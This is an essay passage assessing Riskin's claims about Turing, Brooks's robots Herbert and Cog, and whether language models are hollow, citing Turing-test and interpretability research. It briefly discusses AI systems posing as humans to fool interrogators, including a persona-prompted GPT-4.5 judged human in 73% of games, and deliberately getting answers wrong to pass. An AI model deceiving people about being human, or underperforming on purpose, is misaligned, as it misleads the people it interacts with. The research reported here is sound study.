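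Braithwaite later returned to his point and suggested that the machine might need emotions to switch it to a different way of working when its surroundings no longer satisfied its appetites. He added that even a tantrum can serve a purpose. Turing answered that he didn't plan to teach a machine to throw scenes, but that such effects would probably appear "as a sort of by-product of genuine teaching", and that the teacher would be more interested in curbing them.

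This reply is hard to fit into Riskin's account. Ashby and Walter had chosen their machines' goals, whereas Turing expected that a machine might develop something like emotions that nobody had put there. This was only a guess, since he had no such machine, but it brought him closer to active mechanism.

### Did Turing deny that minds exist?

Riskin argues that Turing's paper is "fundamentally and strangely at odds with itself". Its dialogues present what seems to be a person, but she thinks Turing's theory doesn't allow for one. She says that, under this theory, a thing can seem intelligent only to an observer who doesn't know all its rules. Turing wrote that the teacher of a learning machine would often be largely ignorant of what went on inside it. Riskin concludes that he placed intelligence in "the ignorant eye of the beholder", much as Ashby had compared belief in "real" intelligence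 to a child's belief in magic.

Some of Turing's remarks support Riskin. In the broadcast he said that as soon as people can see cause and effect in a brain, they stop calling it thinking and call it "unimaginative donkey-work". In the 1950 paper he compared the mind to an onion. Each function we can explain mechanically is a skin to strip off in the search for the "real" mind, and if the last skin has nothing in it, then "the whole mind is mechanical". Turing did not say that the last skin was empty, though, and he described the passage as a recitation meant to encourage belief rather than an argument.

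Turing came closest to Riskin's version in the last section of his 1948 report, headed "Intelligence as an emotional concept". He wrote that whether a thing seems intelligent depends as much on the observer's "state of mind and training" as on the thing's own properties. One person may see intelligence where another, who has worked out the rules, does not. But Turing still gave the thing's own properties an equal share. Intelligence could depend partly on the observer and still be real, just as most people accept that tomatoes are red even though their redness depends partly on human eyes.

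Several of Riskin's other quotations mean something different in context. She quotes Turing's phrase that the only way to be sure a machine thinks is "to be the machine and to feel oneself thinking". Turing was describing the extreme form of Jefferson's position, which he thought Jefferson would not want to hold. In the same passage he acknowledged a "mystery about consciousness", but said nobody had to solve it before answering his question about the game.

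Riskin also says that Turing seemed to confuse acting freely with acting arbitrarily when he suggested using a roulette wheel or a supply of radium to give a machine the appearance of free will. She places the suggestion in the 1952 discussion, but it comes from a radio talk he gave in May 1951. There he left open whether human free will is an illusion or is real but impossible to detect from behaviour. In the 1950 paper he had noted that people sometimes say a computer with a random element has free will, but that he would not use the phrase himself.

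Riskin writes that Turing thought a complete set of laws governed human behaviour. In the paper he argued, more cautiously, that nobody could ever search long enough to be sure there were no such laws. As evidence he described a small program on the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-figure number with another number. The program followed exact rules, but he defied anyone to work out from its replies what it would do next.

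Riskin's clearest misreading is of Newman. In the broadcast, he said that people are disappointed to learn that computers only add, multiply and use the results to decide what to do next. He compared these people to someone who looks at the mosaics in Ravenna through binoculars and declares that they "aren't really pictures at all", only coloured stones and cement. Riskin takes this to mean that thought disappears when one looks closely at its parts. Newman was making fun of that conclusion, since the mosaics are pictures. He went on to say that it was not obvious what patterns of thought a machine's simple parts could imitate.

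Other scholars find a more positive theory in Turing. Proudfoot notes in IEEE Spectrum that Turing refused to define thinking. She takes his main message to be that people should not hold machines to a higher standard than one another, since nobody puts a friend's brain under a microscope before deciding that the friend thinks. In *Has AI Succeeded?*, Rapaport (2026) similarly regards the test as a way to judge intelligence without defining it.

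Gonçalves (2024), in *Passed the Turing Test*, calls the game a thought experiment in support of machines that learn. He quotes another talk from 1951, in which Turing said it would be a "gross form of cheating" to arrange a machine's education so that the machine automatically grew into a structure its makers had already planned. Turing thought this almost as bad as hiding a man inside the machine. This passage is strong evidence against Riskin's reading, because if only appearances counted, it would not matter how a machine got its answers.

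The charge that Turing denied the existence of minds is therefore weak. Riskin has a stronger argument when she says that his approach doesn't explain what understanding is. Turing set that problem aside in 1950, although he said in his May 1951 talk that trying to build a thinking machine would help people find out how they themselves think.

### Turing's questions to ChatGPT

On April 17, 2023, Riskin put Turing's questions to ChatGPT. Its sonnet on the Forth Bridge ran to 28 lines, twice the proper length. It did the sum instantly and correctly. In the chess problem, it announced checkmate after moving the rook to a square from which the rook didn't attack the king. When Riskin suggested "a spring day", it answered "Certainly!" and wrote a new poem beginning "Shall I compare thee to a spring day?" That line is a syllable short, which Turing's witness would have noticed. ChatGPT accepted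 a winter's day just as readily. It also said that Mr Pickwick had no particular connection with Christmas, although Christmas is prominent in *The Pickwick Papers*.

To Riskin, these answers were like false books in a stage set, convincing until one looks closely. They are now more than three and a half years old, and OpenAI has replaced the model behind ChatGPT several times since, so the mistakes are weak evidence of what language models can do today. The exchange also wasn't an imitation game, because Riskin knew she was talking to a machine, there was no human witness to compare it with, and ChatGPT called itself "an AI language model" rather than trying to pass as a person, which in Turing's game would have meant getting the sum wrong on purpose.

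In 2023, Riskin doubted that the people who said such programs had passed the test had tried the real version. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California, San Diego, tried it in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), which Rapaport cites as a pass. In two randomised experiments with separate groups of people, each interrogator had simultaneous five-minute text conversations with a person and a machine, then decided which was the person. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to adopt a humanlike persona, interrogators picked it as the human 73% of the time. Meta's LLaMa-3.1, with the same instruction, reached 56%. Both results were well above the 30% in Turing's forecast, though they came about 25 years later than he had expected. They also came at least 27 years earlier than he predicted on the radio, if five minutes is long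 enough to count as a game with no questions barred.

The other two systems did much worse. Interrogators chose GPT-4o, which had no persona, as the human 21% of the time, and ELIZA, a simple scripted chatbot from the 1960s, 23% of the time. GPT-4o was far more capable than ELIZA, so the test seems to measure how well a system imitates a human at least as much as how intelligent it is. This supports Riskin's view that passing doesn't prove intelligence.

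The result is more awkward for the method Riskin prefers. She writes that people recognise an intelligent being by "a kind of sympathetic identification", a "latching of minds", and that a machine that could converse like Turing's witness might offer a compelling indication of intelligence. This method also relies on an observer's impression of a conversation, although she believes the observer is detecting something real. Jones and Bergen's interrogators had a real person to latch on to, but they chose the machine in nearly three-quarters of the games against GPT-4.5 with its persona. Five minutes of typing to a stranger may be too short for the recognition she has in mind, which an experiment with much longer conversations could test.

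## Symbolic AI, Brooks's robots and language models

The field that grew out of Turing's work got its name in a 1955 grant proposal, a year after his death. The linguist Emily Bender recounts in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that John McCarthy coined the term "artificial intelligence" for a 1956 summer project at Dartmouth College, which he planned with Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon. The four conjectured that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. Bender calls the term marketing, meant partly to appeal to a funder and partly to distance the project from Wiener's cybernetics.

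### Shakey and its critics

Symbolic AI, which prevailed for the next three decades, treats thinking as the manipulation of symbols by explicit rules. One of its best-known programs, STRIPS, planned the movements of Shakey, a wheeled robot that the Stanford Research Institute built in the late 1960s. According to *New approaches*, an article by the MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks, Shakey's television camera sent pictures to a separate computer, which turned them into statements of formal logic and merged these with its model of the rooms. STRIPS then used the model to find a sequence of actions.

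STRIPS worked backwards from a goal. Suppose the model contains the statements "Shakey is in room 1" and "the box is in room 2", and the goal is "the box is in room 1". The program looks for an action that would make the goal true and finds "push the box from room 2 to room 1". That action requires Shakey to be in room 2, which is false, so being in room 2 becomes a new goal. "Go from room 1 to room 2" achieves it. The plan is to go to room 2 and push the box to room 1. For each action, the program deletes the statements that the action makes false, adds those it makes true, and assumes that nothing else has changed.

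This assumption is safe in a tidy room, but in a busy one someone may move the box. Brooks writes that Shakey worked only because its engineers had carefully prepared its surroundings. Twenty years later, nobody had demonstrated a mobile robot that matched all its abilities in an ordinary office.

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at Berkeley, thought the whole approach was mistaken. According to Riskin's summary in The New York Review of Books, he argued that thinking is a continual physical engagement with the world, so it needs the rest of the body as well as the brain. He denied that the brain is a digital computer that follows formal rules. On his view, a person can step around a chair without first describing it.

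His Berkeley colleague John Searle raised an objection that would apply even to a computer with a body. In 1980 Searle imagined himself locked in a room, receiving Chinese writing and following English instructions for composing replies. People outside would think someone in the room understood Chinese, but Searle would understand none of it. He concluded that a computer can produce the right answers by following a program without understanding them.

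Some critics replied that the understanding might belong to the whole room, and others that a program could gain it by controlling a robot with cameras and arms. Searle answered that he could memorise all the instructions and still know no Chinese, and that signals from a camera would reach him as more symbols. He thought that understanding depends on the biochemistry of the brain, as lactation depends on that of the body. But a simulated calculator gives real answers even though a simulated cow gives no milk, so Searle needs a further reason to think that understanding is more like lactation than arithmetic.

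### Herbert and the soda cans

Riskin presents the robots of the 1980s as a response to Dreyfus. Brooks gives a more personal history in *A Talk by Rodney Brooks*. He had been trying to move a robot arm without collisions, and the algebra was becoming unmanageable, yet an insect can fly around with about a hundred thousand neurons. He then spent a month in southern Thailand with his wife's relatives, who spoke no English. With nothing to do but think, he decided that animals must link sensing directly to action. He reasoned that evolution must have added new links to the old ones, because animals in every generation had to survive and couldn't have done so while their nervous systems were taken apart and rewired.

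Brooks turned this idea into the subsumption architecture, which builds a robot's control system in layers. Each layer links sensors to motors and can work without the layers above it. Brooks (1990), in *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, describes three layers in his first robot, Allen:

- The bottom layer treated every sonar echo as a push away from an obstacle. An object one metre away pushed four times as hard as one two metres away, and the robot moved in the direction of the combined push. A separate reflex stopped it if something was right in front. With only this layer, Allen sat in the middle of a room until someone approached, then scurried away.
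- The middle layer made Allen wander. About every ten seconds it generated a random direction and added this to the push from obstacles.
- The top layer looked for distant places and steered towards them, using the turning of the wheels to measure progress.

A higher layer overrides a lower one by "suppression". It has a wire that taps into one of the lower layer's wires, and each message on the tap replaces the original signal for two ticks of the robot's clock, or about 0.08 seconds. If the higher layer stops sending messages, the lower layer's signals get through again almost at once. Allen's top layer suppressed the direction chosen by the wandering layer, but the stopping reflex kept working.

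Herbert, a more ambitious robot, had 24 slow processors, 30 infrared sensors, a laser for measuring distance and an arm with sensors on the hand. Jonathan Connell, a member of Brooks's group, programmed it to wander into people's offices and take empty soda cans from their desks. Each of its modules read its own sensors and sent commands to a network, which selected the command that reached the motors when two conflicted. The modules sent no messages to one another.

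| What the sensors detected | What the module did |
|---|---|
| An obstacle near the body (infrared) | Steered away |
| A can-shaped object ahead (laser) | Drove until the arm was in front of it |
| The wheels had stopped | Started the arm searching |
| A can near the hand | Moved the fingers to either side of it |
| Something between the fingers (infrared beam) | Closed the hand |
| The hand had closed on something | Pulled the arm back |

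When the laser module found a can, it lined the robot up and the wheels stopped. This set off the arm, without any signal from the laser module. Herbert used the current state of its own body and the desk instead of a stored model. Brooks's slogan for this was that "the world is its own best model", because it is always up to date.

Shakey's goal was a statement in a computer's memory, but Herbert contained no such statement. The module that closed the hand responded to anything that broke the beam. If a person put a can between the fingers, Herbert took it and pulled back its arm as if it had found the can itself. A robot with a plan would have had to detect that the plan was out of date, whereas no module in Herbert compared what had happened with what was supposed to happen.

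Tom and Jerry, an even simpler pair of robots, show how a machine can seem to have a purpose that is not written into its program. They were toy cars, each with a control program that fitted on a single chip with 256 logic gates. One layer of the program steered the car towards moving objects, and another stopped it when something was too close. Together the layers made the car follow people at a short distance, although neither had a rule for doing so.

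### Cog, Kismet and the "juice"

Grey Walter's tortoise had also found its way around using a few direct links from sensing to action. In *Flesh and Machines* (2002), Brooks recalls reading Walter's *The Living Brain* as a boy in Adelaide and building his own tortoise, Norman, with transistors instead of valves. His *Chronicle of cybernetics pioneers* (2010) reviews a history of the British researchers whose imitations of animal brains helped to start robotics.

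Brooks later moved from insect-like robots to humanoid ones. Cog, begun in 1993, turned its eyes and then its head towards a sound. Kismet, which Cynthia Breazeal built in the same laboratory, had a cartoon-like face that displayed happiness, sadness and interest. In the working draft of her introduction, Riskin describes visiting both and finding them unsettling. They reminded her of a clockwork peasant in the Jura that sniffs a truffle, shakes its head and closes its eyes. She writes that such machines seem to reduce consciousness to a combination of movements but, "of course, they don't."

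Brooks had a similar reaction to Cog. He said it seemed "eerily human" even to the graduate students who had designed it and knew how little it contained. A videotape showed Breazeal, then called Cynthia Ferrell, and Cog taking turns to pick up a whiteboard eraser and put it down. Nobody had programmed Cog to take turns. Brooks realised that Breazeal had been leading the robot through the game, as a mother leads a child to do things the child can't quite do alone.

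Ferrell, who was both observer and participant, supplied most of the purpose in Cog's turn-taking. Cog would not have taken turns without her, whereas Herbert could find a can on its own.

Cog also fell well short of its builders' hopes. They wanted to use it to test the ideas of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that the brain has no central place where consciousness comes together. Joanna Bryson, who worked on the project from 1993 to 1995, says in *The attentional spotlight* that it never came near this aim.

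Brooks himself thought something was missing. In Riskin's draft, he says that if artificial creatures ever gain life and consciousness, it will be through a kind of mechanical evolution. This evolution would produce some unknown "new stuff", or "the juice", that would also explain perception and cognition.

Huxley would have found "the juice" easy to criticize because, like "aquosity", it only names what people can't explain. But Brooks treated it as something for researchers to discover, and his guess that it would emerge through evolution left no role for a designer. This brings him closer to Lamarck's self-making organisms than anything in Herbert does.

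### Does distributed control deny agency?

These robots look like heirs of active mechanism because they are restless and constantly respond to their surroundings. Riskin nonetheless argues in The New York Review of Books that "even Brooks" put intelligence and cognition "in the eye of the observer", and that he considered his robots' apparent central purposes an illusion. Scialabba reports that her book similarly describes both sides of the wider dispute, the embodied and computational camps, as explicitly rejecting any appeal to individual agency or purpose, although she draws hope from their argument remaining unsettled.

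Brooks's criticism of symbolic AI helps Riskin's case. He says that the reasoning part of a symbolic system works the same way whatever its symbols mean, and that the process as a whole makes sense only to an observer who knows what they refer to. So an observer supplies the meaning of Shakey's symbols, just as an observer supplies the overall purpose of Herbert's movements.

But Brooks denies less about his own robots than Riskin suggests. In a 1991 passage quoted in the blog post *Brooks and a robot having a hug* (2013), he says that an observer wrongly attributes "a central representation or central control" to the robot. He says it has "a collection of competing behaviors", and a coherent pattern appears "in the eye of an observer". The observer is wrong about where the control is, but there is still control. His robot Herbert ends up holding the can whether or not anyone is watching,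 and if somebody moves the can before the wheels stop, Herbert can line itself up again.

Whether this explains agency or denies it depends partly on what one expects of an explanation. If one of Herbert's modules wanted cans, Brooks would still have to explain how that module could want something. To avoid this regress, an explanation has to reach parts that lack the property it explains. But Riskin regards agency as a basic feature of nature, like force, so an account that builds it from parts without agency will always look to her like a denial.

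Riskin is more generous to Descartes than to Brooks. She praises Descartes for using machinery to explain life without explaining it away. Brooks could claim the same defence, since he used simple links to explain how an animal finds its way about without denying that it does.

Riskin could still object that the goal of collecting cans was Connell's, not Herbert's. Connell chose the modules and their priorities so that the robot would collect cans, much as Ashby chose the limits for his homeostat's needles. On that view, "no part holds the goal" means only that the goal was in the programmer's head. Subsumption explains how a machine can act purposefully without a central plan, but not how it could acquire a purpose of its own.

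### Are language models hollow?

Language models belong to neither symbolic AI nor Brooks's robotics. Brooks wrote that "typed input and output are no longer of interest", because typing has no grounding in the physical world. He also inferred from the history of life that movement and perception are harder than reasoning, because they took most of evolution to develop. Single cells appeared roughly 3.5 billion years ago, and writing less than 5,000 years ago.

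Language models have since learned to write essays and computer programs from enormous amounts of text, without first learning to move. This counts against Dreyfus's claim that such abilities need a body. But language models do not support symbolic AI either, because nobody wrote down the rules they use. Training adjusts billions of numbers in a network to make it better at predicting the next piece of text.

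Riskin links these models to the founders of AI through the emptiness axiom, the denial of real intelligence that she traces from Turing and Ashby to Brooks. She finds it even in Searle, who said that an unconscious process can have only "as-if" intelligence. Her evidence is his view that people should say only that their small eye movements keep an image steady, not that they make the movements for that purpose. But Searle was criticising explanations that attribute unconscious reasoning to a reflex. He believed that conscious intentions are real and cause people to act, so he is a poor example of the axiom.

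Riskin concludes from the axiom that language models are "products of an engineering program founded on the denial of intelligence" and that the result is "an extremely complex yet hollow system". When a student wondered whether he too just derived patterns from experience and repeated them in a different form, she answered, "There's no 'I' in ChatGPT." She concedes that it would be dogmatic to rule out intelligence only because ChatGPT is a computer system. Apart from her comparison with Turing's dialogues, her case therefore depends heavily on what the field's founders believed.

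Shapin's remark about the watchmaker is a good reply to this. If it makes little difference to the watch whether its maker thinks the springs are sentient, her opinion is no evidence of whether they are. For example, Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks helped make language models possible, has said publicly that these models understand what they are saying. Many of his colleagues disagree, but they train the same kinds of network by the same methods. Whether a machine understands doesn't depend on Hinton's belief or Ashby's disbelief.

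The comparison has a limit, because some beliefs do change what people build. Brooks built Herbert rather than another Shakey because he had a different theory of how animals work. But Riskin's argument depends on a different kind of belief, about whether the finished machine really has a mind.

Looking inside a language model is a better way to find out whether it is hollow. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic did this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They built a more readable stand-in for the network of Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models. The stand-in's components, called features, become active for particular words or ideas. The researchers then changed the corresponding activity in the original model to see how this affected the output.

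In one experiment, the researchers asked the model for a rhyming couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model added a line about hunger that ended in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the end of the first line, before the model had written any of the second. The researchers had more or less expected the model to look for a rhyme only when it reached the last word, since a language model writes one piece of text at a time. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they inserted "green", it wrote a line that led up to "green", which doesn't rhyme with "grab it". They found such features in only about half of the poems they examined, so the model may not always plan this way.

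This goal is small and lasts for one line of verse, but it is in the machine. Herbert had nothing like it. Changing the chosen ending changes the words that come before it. The finding also goes against the view Riskin attributes to Turing, that apparent intelligence disappears once an observer knows how a thing works. When the researchers looked inside the model, they found more planning than they had expected from outside.

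The experiment did not test for an "I" or find one, and it does not show that the model understands hunger or rabbits. But agency in Riskin's sense requires neither a self nor consciousness, since she attributes it to a plant that seeks sunlight. The model's plan for the rhyme fits the part of her definition about inner origin about as well as the plant's turning does. A user's request sets off the planning, as light sets off the turning, and both responses depend on what is inside the model or the plant.

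The experiment doesn't support the rest of her definition, that an agent's acts are neither predetermined nor random. Given the same text, the network calculates the same probabilities for the next word, apart from tiny differences in computer arithmetic. The program then either takes the most likely word or uses random numbers to pick one. Some combination of calculation and chance produced "rabbit" rather than "habit", and nothing the researchers found suggests a third factor.
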